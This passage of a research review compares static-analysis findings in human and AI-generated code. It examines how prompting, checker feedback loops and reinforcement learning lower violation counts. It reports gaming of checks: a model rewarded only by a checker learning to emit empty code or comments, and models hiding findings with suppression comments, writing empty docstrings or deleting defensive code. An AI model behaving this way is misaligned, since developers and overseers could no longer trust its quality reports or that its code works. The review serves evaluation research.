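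Nearly half of the human Python findings (202,259) may be an artifact of how the code was checked. They all break one rule, which forbids code outside a class from using class members whose names begin with an underscore. A method may use such members of its own class. But the researchers checked each function separately and describe wrapping only the Java ones in a dummy class, so Pylint may have treated ordinary Python methods as outside code. The researchers instead attribute these findings to a common habit in open-source projects. Without this rule, human Python code falls from 118 findings per KLOC to 62, while GPT-3.5's falls only from 95 to about 92, which gives human code the lowest density in all three languages.

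#### Is human C less secure?

In C, human code had the most high-severity security findings, with 13,565 against 5,941 for gpt-oss, 6,580 for Qwen and 11,491 for DeepSeek. The researchers conclude that the usual pattern reverses in this language. But the human functions were about two to four times as long as the models' functions. Per thousand lines, human code had roughly 1.8 findings, compared with 1.5 for gpt-oss, 1.9 for Qwen and 5.8 for DeepSeek, so only gpt-oss had a lower rate than people. Qwen's count may be too low, because 16% of its C outputs were empty or didn't parse.

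#### Complexity adds little once length is known

Researchers sometimes use complexity scores instead of counting faults. In the human Java code, the number of branches in a function correlated with its number of findings at about 0.49, on a scale from −1 to 1. Holding length constant reduced this to 0.13. For the maintainability index, a score that combines length, branching and vocabulary, the same adjustment moved the correlation from −0.51 to −0.01. After adjustment, no overall correlation between complexity and security findings exceeded 0.21 in either direction, for any author or language.

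C functions with more parameters had more findings about interfaces (a correlation of 0.56 in human code). This is one of the few stronger correlations that remained, but it is partly circular because most of those findings came from a clang-tidy check for neighbouring parameters of the same type, which can only flag functions with at least two parameters.

Code from every model scored better than human code on the maintainability index. Short functions score higher on this index, so the result is weak evidence that the models' code is easier to maintain.

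#### A newer model

*Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) had already reported the pattern for Python and Java, where model code was simpler but had more high-risk vulnerabilities. The larger study extends that work, so their agreement is not an independent replication.

The results for Claude Opus 4.8 are a better guide to recent models. It was tested on 600 difficult tasks, drawn from those on which at least two of the older models had three or more findings each. Claude's functions were almost as long as the human ones in Python and Java, and 79% as long in C, so very short functions seem to be specific to the older models. Claude had only 1.5% fewer findings in total than the human code. Its functions still had security findings more often, at 30% against 23% for the human ones, and the gap was widest in Python, at 28% against 15.5%.

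All the human functions were public, so any of these models may have trained on them. Improta and colleagues argue that memorised code would make the models' output look more human, so the true differences would be larger than the measured ones. By the same reasoning, Claude's code could resemble the human code partly because Claude memorised some of it.

### Contest solutions as a baseline

*Is LLM-Generated Code More Maintainable & Reliable than Human-Written Code?* compares GPT-4o's solutions with human ones from programming contests and practice sites. The problems come from APPS, a public dataset of 10,000 Python problems at three levels of difficulty. Molison and colleagues gave GPT-4o the problem alone, added sample solutions to the prompt, or first fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on 240 problems with answers. They checked the code with SonarQube and concluded that GPT-4o's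 code had far fewer bugs than the human code, and fewer code smells in most cases.

They describe human "bug rates" of 71 to 87.5%, but these aren't the percentages of programs with bugs. At each level, the figures for all four groups add up to 100%, so they are shares of the bugs found:

| Share of findings | Human | Problem alone | With samples | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs, introductory | 89% | 8% | 3% | 0% |
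| Bugs, interview | 83% | 4% | 4% | 9% |
| Bugs, competition | 95% | 1% | 3% | 1% |
| Smells, introductory | 22% | 51% | 27% | <1% |
| Smells, interview | 28% | 33% | 24% | 15% |
| Smells, competition | 40% | 32% | 27% | 1% |

The unrounded bug percentages fit totals of 64, 362 and 73 bugs at the three levels. With those totals, the human code has 427 bugs and the code GPT-4o wrote from the problem alone has 20. We can't compare bug rates without also knowing the number of programs in each group. APPS has several human solutions for many problems, and the researchers don't say how many they checked. The fine-tuned model was tested on only 480 problems, so its small shares of the bugs may partly reflect a small group.

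GPT-4o's code was also often wrong. In a sample of 15 programs from each group, all the human programs passed their tests, compared with only 8 that GPT-4o wrote from the problem alone and 7 from the fine-tuned model. When the prompt included example solutions, 13 passed, but the examples were human solutions to the same problem, so GPT-4o could have copied them.

Contest programmers also have little reason to write maintainable code, since they write for an automatic judge and may never open the file again. In one human-written program, SonarQube reported a critical issue for the line `from itertools import *`, which imports all of a module's public names and did nothing in that program. In VulBench-CPP, too, clang-tidy flagged human contest code more often than model code.

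The result can reverse when model code is compared with more carefully written human code. Kadam cites a study by Paul and colleagues that compared Java code from four models with professionally written reference solutions. Every model's code had more smells than the reference solutions, and the gap grew with the complexity of the task. GPT-4o may well write tidier code than people in a contest, but that doesn't mean its code is tidier than that of professional developers.

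### Tracing an issue to a commit

In a real repository, people and models edit the same files, so a checker's total for a file doesn't show who introduced which problems. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) instead checked each file before and after a commit (a saved set of changes).

One of their examples comes from Intel's librealsense project. GitHub Copilot replaced a number with a named constant but never defined the constant. In simplified form:

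```python
# Before the commit: no finding
time.sleep(3)

# After the commit: undefined variable
time.sleep(DEVICE_INIT_SLEEP_SEC)
```

The researchers first paired findings that had the same rule and message at the same or a nearby line in both versions, so that an old finding wouldn't look new just because someone had inserted text above it. They counted a finding as introduced if it appeared only after the commit, on a line the commit had changed, and as fixed if it appeared only before. In this example, the undefined variable counts as introduced by Copilot's commit. A maintainer added the missing definition three weeks later.

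The method counts fixes more readily than new issues. Suppose a commit deletes the only line that uses an import. Pylint now reports the import as unused, but the commit didn't change the import line, so the finding doesn't count as introduced. If a later commit uses the import again, the same finding disappears and counts as fixed.

#### What the AI commits added

Liu and colleagues applied this method to 302,579 commits from 6,299 popular GitHub repositories, using Pylint for Python, ESLint for JavaScript and TypeScript, and Semgrep for security. The commits had labels identifying Copilot, Claude, Cursor, Gemini or Devin, such as a bot's account name or a line naming the tool as co-author.

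The commits introduced 484,366 issues, 89% of them code smells. But 91% of the commits introduced none, and the rest averaged 17.5 each. The labelled commits also fixed slightly more smells than they introduced (439,817 against 432,748). That difference is under 2%, so the bias towards fixes could explain it. But the commits introduced about 1.5 security issues for each one they fixed.

These figures don't show whether the AI tools did better or worse than people, because the study has no human commits for comparison. Liu and colleagues left them out because developers can use AI without labelling it, so an "unlabelled" group would contain an unknown amount of AI code. The commits labelled as AI may also include human code, since a person may have written part of a co-authored commit. The researchers inspected 99 commits by hand and confirmed every label, but they relied on the same Git records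 that had produced the labels. Their inspection therefore showed that the labelling rules worked as intended, but it couldn't establish whether a model wrote each line.

#### How many issues persist?

Of the 464,900 issues the researchers could follow, 22.7% were still in the latest version of the code. The share was 21% for issues less than three months old and 23% for those more than nine months old. This suggests that most issues either disappear early or stay for a long time. An issue also counts as resolved if someone deletes or rewrites the file, so some of the issues that disappeared weren't repaired.

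The true share of issues that survive may depend heavily on how one weights the commits. Liu and colleagues also checked 99 issues by hand, and their accuracy figures imply that 48 of those had survived. A sample that represented all the issues equally would be expected to have about 22. The sampled issues came from commits that the researchers had verified by hand, so a few commits with huge numbers of short-lived issues may have influenced the sample less than the full total. An issue in an ordinary AI commit could have a chance of survival closer to a half than to a quarter.

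Ghammam and Almukhtar (2026), in *AI builds, We Analyze*, made a similar before-and-after comparison for build files, which tell a computer how to assemble a program. Of 945 files that AI agents had changed or created, 66 gained a total of 364 smells and 31 lost a total of 54, though newly created files could only gain smells. This study has no human baseline either.

### What changed when projects adopted Cursor

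In *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, He, Miller and colleagues (2025) compared 806 GitHub projects that had added a configuration file for Cursor with 1,380 that had not. They matched the projects by programming language, age and recent activity, because a fast-growing project may be more likely to adopt a new tool and would gain warnings even without it.

Their method is called difference-in-differences. It compares the change in the adopting projects with the change in the others over the same months. Suppose that SonarQube warnings rise from 200 to 300 in the adopting projects and from 200 to 240 in the rest:

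```text
effect = (300 / 200) / (240 / 200) − 1
       = 1.5 / 1.2 − 1
       = 25%
```

The result is a fair estimate of Cursor's effect only if both groups would have followed the same trend without it. Nobody can observe that directly, but the two groups' trends did not differ significantly before adoption. The actual calculation is more complicated because projects adopted Cursor in different months. The researchers used data from projects that had not yet adopted Cursor, or never did, to predict how many warnings each adopting project would have had without it. They then compared these predictions with the actual counts.

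After adoption, warnings were 30% higher and code complexity was 42% higher than predicted. (The 42% is from the results table; the discussion section gives 25%.) The amount of new code jumped in the first month, but that increase was gone after two months, while the extra warnings and complexity remained.

To allow for the growth in code, He and colleagues fitted a second model of how code size, pace of work and warnings affect one another over time. In it, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings, and its effect on complexity fell to 9%. The researchers conclude that much of the increase in warnings came from writing more code faster. That is plausible, but the first model also controlled for lines of code. The second model also differs in other ways, such as accounting for the previous month's warnings, so size alone may not explain why the first model's 30% effect on warnings disappears.

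The comparison is also between Cursor and whatever the other developers were using, which often included AI. Among the adopters, 382 showed possible signs of other AI tools. A configuration file doesn't show how much anyone used Cursor or which lines it wrote. The study therefore measures how adopting Cursor affects a project, not how human and model code differ.

### Code that developers kept

*A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) compares code in real projects that was likely AI-generated with matched human code. The two were similar in structure. The AI code had more comments and was reused less by other files, and the security differences depended on the programming language.

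The model code in the repositories was structurally similar to human code, whereas the functions that GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen wrote from docstrings were about half as long as human ones. Developers had chosen to keep the repository code and had probably discarded or repaired incomplete functions, which could explain the difference. Newer models may also have contributed, since Claude Opus 4.8's functions were much closer to human length.

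The result about comments needs more caution. According to Improta and colleagues, the study used hand-written filters and a language model to identify AI code. If the model is more likely to label heavily commented code as AI-written, the selected code will have many comments even if AI code generally does not.

### Why the results differ

The studies agree most about security in Python. All four models tested on docstrings had security findings in a larger share of their functions than the human authors did, though the difference was tiny for Qwen. The labelled GitHub commits, which included Python, also added more security issues than they removed. SonarQube found no vulnerabilities in either the human or the GPT-4o contest programs, but those tasks offer few opportunities for one.

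Language appears to matter as well. In Java, Semgrep flagged 2 to 6.5 times as many functions by the older models as by people, but in C it flagged 0.75 to 1.05 times as many. Semgrep's rules differ between languages, which may explain part of the gap. For ordinary findings, we can't separate the effect of the language from that of the checker, because each language had its own checker. Qwen had more findings than any other author in Python and fewer than any other in Java. It may write better Java, or PMD may have fewer rules against the patterns it tends to use.

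A stronger study would compare AI and human commits of similar size in the same projects, with reliable records of who wrote what. Companies are better placed to do this than researchers who rely on public labels. The closest example is Google's study of its own C++, which reported slightly fewer static-analysis findings per line in model-written code.

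## What happens when models are prompted or trained to lower the count?

A violation count is easy to compute, so it is easy to optimize for. A developer can ask for clean code in the prompt, send the checker's findings back to the model, or train the model on code that the checker accepts. With any of these methods, the model may lower the count by improving the code, but it may also do so by deleting code, hiding findings, or rewording a line until it no longer matches a rule.

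Most of the evidence comes from Kadam's review and experiments. The four main models were Claude Opus 5.5, gpt-oss-120b (an open model from OpenAI), and the 31B and 26B versions of Google's Gemma 4.

### Asking for better code

In Kadam's one-call tests, the general quality instruction raised the density of maintainability issues in SonarQube by 4 to 7 per 1,000 lines of code, depending on the model. The programs also grew by 9 to 14%, but length alone can't explain a rise in density. Asking the model to plan the program's structure first also raised the density, by 1 to 8 issues per 1,000 lines.

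The prompts for these tasks already included a requirement, such as one about naming or comments, so the experiment measured the effect of a second request for quality. A first request may have a larger effect. Kadam cites a study in which Pylint reported fewer problems when the prompt described the model as a developer who "follows best coding practices for maintainability", though the code was slightly less correct.

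Specific rules, such as those in the MISRA prompt lists, seem to work better than general requests like these.

### Sending the findings back

In an analyser feedback loop, a program runs the checker on the model's code and returns the findings for correction. Blyth, Licorish and colleagues (2025), in *Static Analysis as a Feedback Loop*, used Bandit and Pylint with GPT-4o on 470 Python tasks. Their loop works roughly like this:

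```text
current = the model's first program
repeat up to ten times, while current has findings:
    choose some findings, usually the serious ones
    revised = the model's attempt to fix them
    if only one of the two programs passes the tests:
        keep that one
    otherwise:
        keep revised unless its weighted findings went up
```

Each security finding has a weight of 10 to 30, depending on its severity, and each Pylint finding has a weight of 3. The test condition prevents the model from removing every finding by deleting the program.

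When the loop returned two findings at a time, the share of programs with a security finding fell from 45% to 13%, and the share with a style finding from 86% to 18%. The share that passed their tests rose from 37% to 47%. The checkers may have contributed little to that increase, because the loop also sent the model the error details when a test failed.

More than half of the final programs still failed their tests. The gate did not protect these programs, because when both versions fail, the loop keeps the one with the lower weighted total, even if it is further from working.

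One of the paper's own examples illustrates how a fix can satisfy a checker and break the program. The function counts the rows in a database table, and Bandit warned about possible SQL injection. In simplified form, GPT-4o made this change:

```python
# Before: Bandit warns about the query
cursor.execute(f"SELECT COUNT(*) FROM {table_name}")

# After: no warning, but SQLite rejects the query
cursor.execute("SELECT COUNT(*) FROM ?", (table_name,))
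```

Blyth and colleagues count this finding as resolved. But in SQLite, a question mark can stand for a value but not a table name, so the new query always fails. The function then catches the error, prints a message and returns nothing. A correct fix would check the name against a list of permitted tables before building the query, though Bandit would probably still warn about it. A good test would catch the broken version, so the gate's reliability depends on the quality of its tests.

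### Best-of-n and equal budgets

A loop that calls the model four times has an advantage over a single attempt even if the feedback is useless. Suppose a model writes four separate programs for one task, with 9, 4, 7 and 8 findings. Keeping the cleanest program gives 4 findings, which is 43% below the average of 7, even though the model received no feedback.

This method is called best-of-n sampling, and a feedback loop should be compared with it using the same number of calls. In Kadam's version, a script discarded the samples that failed the task's public examples, then picked the remaining sample with the lowest weighted total of findings from Pylint, Bandit and Safety (a security tool). The feedback loop used the same three tools, returned up to three findings per round, and kept a revision only if it passed the public examples and had fewer findings.

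The table compares them with a budget of four calls. Claude Opus 5.5 was the judge and rated each program's readability and maintainability from 1 to 5.

| | Claude Opus 5.5 | gpt-oss-120b | Gemma 4 31B | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Issues per KLOC:** one attempt | 21.4 | 29.2 | 26.5 | 28.9 |
| Best of four | 15.3 | 21.8 | 19.2 | 20.7 |
| Feedback loop | 7.8 | 11.3 | 10.2 | 10.8 |
| **Judge's rating:** one attempt | 4.30 | 3.55 | 3.74 | 3.96 |
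| Best of four | 4.73 | 3.92 | 4.48 | 4.27 |
| Feedback loop | 4.53 | 3.75 | 3.94 | 3.84 |

The loop removed over 60% of the issues for every model and clearly beat best-of-four. But SonarQube's total includes the reports from Pylint, Bandit and Safety, so using that total is close to scoring the loop with its own feedback.

The judge rated best-of-four above the loop's code for every model, and the loop's code above a single attempt for three of the four. A second judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, also rated best-of-four higher for three models. Human raters scored the loop's code 0.14 points lower on average, within the margin of error of about 0.26. The evidence that the loop's code is harder to read is modest, and there is no sign that it is easier to read, even though the loop halved the issue count.

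The security results were similar. With best-of-four, 31% of Claude's programs had a security issue, compared with 14% with the loop. On CWEval, a benchmark that tests whether code both works and is secure, the scores were 78% and 80% respectively, a difference within the margin of error.

Kadam also tested 66 published techniques on Gemma 4 31B. Of the 29 that target security, 23 had fewer findings from a rule-based detector than best-of-n did, but only 6 scored higher on CWEval.

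Kadam matched the number of calls allowed but not the amount of text, so the budgets were not perfectly equal. The iterative techniques also often stopped early, using about 60% of their allowed calls on average. The feedback loop might do somewhat better if it used all of its calls.

### Did the loop break working programs?

On HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with many more hidden tests, Gemma 4 31B's pass rate fell from 96.06% with one attempt to 86.12% with the revision loop, a drop of 9.94 points, or about 16 of the 164 tasks. Claude's pass rate fell 6.17 points and Gemma 4 26B's fell 5.05, while gpt-oss-120b's rose 3.59. The gate tested revisions only on the public examples, so a revision could pass them and still fail a hidden test.

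No such loss appeared on programming contests held after 1 July 2026, by which time all four models had finished training. The loop changed pass rates on these contests by between −0.7 and +2.4 points, well within the margin of about six points, though a loss of ten points would have been visible.

Kadam offers two explanations, which the data can't distinguish. The models may have memorised solutions to HumanEval, in which case a revision could replace a correct remembered answer with something worse. Or a model that already solves 96% of the tasks may have few wrong answers left to fix and many correct ones that a revision could break.

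The contest results don't fully rule out that the loop lowers scores, because Claude also lost 8.9 points on DeepSWE, a set of 113 tasks in real repositories. The tasks came out in July 2026, about a month after Claude's training ended. Kadam ran this benchmark on nine other models as well, and the loop scored below a single attempt for 11 of the 13. Most of the differences are within the margin of error, and the models all worked on the same tasks, but a small real loss seems more likely than none. A team that uses such a loop on an existing project should run the project's full test suite after each revision.

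### Training on code the checker likes

The simplest way to train with a checker is to filter the training data. *Rewriting Pre-Training Data Boosts LLM Performance in Math and Code* (2025) used a Pylint score of 7 out of 10 as the threshold for Python files. The filter also needed a penalty for comments, because some files were mostly text with hardly any working code for Pylint to flag.

The same weakness is more serious in reinforcement learning, where a model writes many programs and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, first tried a reward based only on a checker. On a set of security tasks, the model learned to return empty code or comments, which earned full marks. Researchers call this reward hacking, meaning that the model learns to earn the reward without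 doing what it was meant to encourage.

Their solution was to average two scores:

```text
quality  = 1 if the checker finds nothing, otherwise 0
function = share of the unit tests that the program passes
reward   = (quality + function) / 2
           or −1 if the program doesn't run
```

They then trained Qwen2.5-Coder models with each kind of reward. The table gives results on 519 held-out Python tasks. The checker was MyPy, which looks for missing or inconsistent type annotations.

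| Reward | 0.5B: passes tests | 0.5B: passes checker | 0.5B: both | 7B: passes tests | 7B: passes checker | 7B: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 20% | 22% | 5% | 59% | 16% | 11% |
| Tests only | 25% | 17% | 8% | 67% | 15% | 12% |
| Checker only | 4% | >99% | 4% | 56% | 94% | 54% |
| Both | 31% | 96% | 29% | 67% | 92% | 62% |

With the checker-only reward, 518 of the small model's 519 programs passed the checker, but only 23 passed their tests. A low violation count therefore did not show that the programs worked. The larger model's test score fell by only about three points, perhaps because it could satisfy MyPy and still solve the task.

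Rewarding the model only for passing tests caused the opposite problem. On 85 database tasks, the 7B model's pass rate rose from 65% to 87%, but the share of its programs with no SQL injection finding fell from 88% to 6%. The tests didn't penalise insecure queries, so the reward didn't favour safe ones.

The combined reward gave the best joint result in both cases, but it gives an empty program 0.5 if it counts as running, the same as a program that passes every test and has one finding. Kadam used a stricter reward for the Gemma models, based on whether a program both passed the tests and had no findings. With best-of-four sampling, the trained models had about a third fewer maintainability issues per KLOC than the untrained ones, while the judge's ratings changed by less than 0.2 points. The trained Gemma 4 31B also scored 7.7 points lower on HumanEval+ than its untrained version did with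 one attempt.

Yao and colleagues measured code quality with the same detectors that supplied the reward. Their results show that the model learned to satisfy those detectors, but a different security tool might find remaining problems.

A checker-based reward can also make programs more correct. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) compared several rewards on four models, using benchmarks that test whether programs work. On three of the four models, a static-checking reward did better overall than a reward for passing tests. This is plausible because some findings, such as an undefined name, point to errors that would crash the program. But a reward for valid syntax alone cut one model's HumanEval score from 65% to 49%, a drop the researchers suspect was due to reward hacking.

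### Hiding a finding instead of fixing it

Most checkers let programmers switch off a warning with a comment. In Java, adding `//NOSONAR` to a line hides all of SonarQube's findings there, so a model can lower its count without changing what the program does.

Some tools deliberately suppress findings. *CodeCureAgent* (2025) describes an agent that decides whether each finding is a false positive, then fixes the real ones and suppresses the rest. If it mistakes a real problem for a false positive, the count falls but the problem remains. *AgenticTyper* (2026) describes a more careful procedure for adding type information to old JavaScript projects. When an agent can't remove an error without changing the program's behaviour, it adds a suppression comment and marks any real bug for a person to review. After each edit, the system compares the compiled code with the original to detect changes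 in behaviour.

There is less evidence about how often models hide findings without being asked to. An undated web page, *codified guidance is insufficient*, describes a project with 1,066 comments that silence a single rule, which forbids code that catches every kind of error. It is unclear from the page whether people or AI agents added the comments. The problem is familiar enough that thai-lint's *lazy ignores linter* flags such comments when AI agents add them without a human-approved justification.

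A study that compares models should report suppression comments separately or run the checker with suppressions turned off, which Ruff and Bandit both allow.

Cosmetic fixes are harder to count. In the study by Blyth and colleagues, GPT-4o fixed 83 to 89% of the findings about missing descriptions of files, classes and functions. A description such as "Main module" passes Pylint's check but gives a reader no useful information. The share of programs with a finding that Pylint classes as an error fell by only 5 to 7 percentage points, from about 21%. The total can therefore fall sharply while many of the more serious findings remain.

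A revision can also remove useful code that no rule checks for. Kadam cites a study in which a model repeatedly revised its own code. Adding a static-analysis gate raised the rate of hidden security losses from 12.5% to 20.8%, because the rules didn't detect that the model had deleted defensive code. In another study, reviewers rejected 55% of the revisions that had passed CodeQL.

### When fixing the finding is the goal

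Models can still repair much faulty code when they are given feedback on it. In *Helping LLMs improve code generation using feedback from testing and static analysis* (Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues, 2026), four models wrote C programs for 100 tasks. They were poor at detecting errors and vulnerabilities, but they repaired 89% of the safety problems when given a report from Infer, Meta's static analyser, and 59% of the incorrect programs when given the results of failed tests. Only 4 to 13% of each model's programs had a safety problem, so the 89% figure comes from a few dozen programs at most. The models are old (Llama 3, Gemma 7B and Mixtral), and current ones may do better.

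A project that follows a coding standard is expected to fix violations, even those that would never cause a fault. Many fixes are small, such as adding a `U` to a constant or `static` to a function, and a model can make hundreds of them quickly. *WhatsCode* (2025) describes a system at WhatsApp that collects existing findings, gives a model the surrounding code and an explanation of the rule, and turns successful fixes into commits for people to review.

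*Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) tested a method that interrupts the model as soon as the checker raises an alert, deletes the last part of the code, and inserts the finding before the model continues. This method used 0.9 to 1.9 times as much output text as ordinary generation, while repeated loops used up to 24.1 times as much. But when an alert conflicted with the task, the models tended to satisfy the alert and break the program. The researchers recommend filtering out such alerts and using the method for rules with a local fix.

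### What to hold back

A violation count can be quite informative about a model's ability, but it can be badly misleading once someone optimises it. Across Kadam's 13 models, those that solved more of the new contest problems also had fewer maintainability issues per KLOC in single attempts, with a correlation of −0.96. With the feedback loop, Gemma 4 31B had 10.2 issues per KLOC, compared with 21.4 for Claude from one attempt, so a ranking by issue density would put Gemma first. Yet Gemma solved 28% of the contest problems and scored 56% on CWEval, while Claude solved 70% and scored 75%.

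This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target. How much this matters depends on what the count is for. After a feedback loop, a team can still use the count to see how many MISRA violations remain in its code, as long as nobody has hidden any findings and the program still works. To judge whether the code is secure or easy to maintain, the team needs evidence that the loop or the training didn't use.

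Using a second checker takes the least effort, but it has to be independent of the first. SonarQube was only partly independent in Kadam's experiment because it included reports from the tools in the loop. Checkers also disagree about ordinary code, so a high count from the second doesn't prove that the model merely learned to satisfy the first. Running the second checker before and after the optimisation is more useful. If the first count falls by 60% and the second hardly changes, the model has probably learned little beyond the first checker's rules.

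Tests should be separated in the same way. The loop can use one set to reject broken revisions, but the final score should come from tests it never ran. For security, the held-out tests should include attempts to attack the program. For maintainability, people can review a sample without knowing which method produced each program, or try to change the code and see what breaks.

A checker held back from training also becomes less reliable as a test when it is used repeatedly to choose between models. If a laboratory trains models with fifty versions of a reward and releases the one that does best under the held-back checker, it has optimised for that checker too, even though the model never received its findings. The laboratory should choose the model before running the held-back checker, and run it only once.
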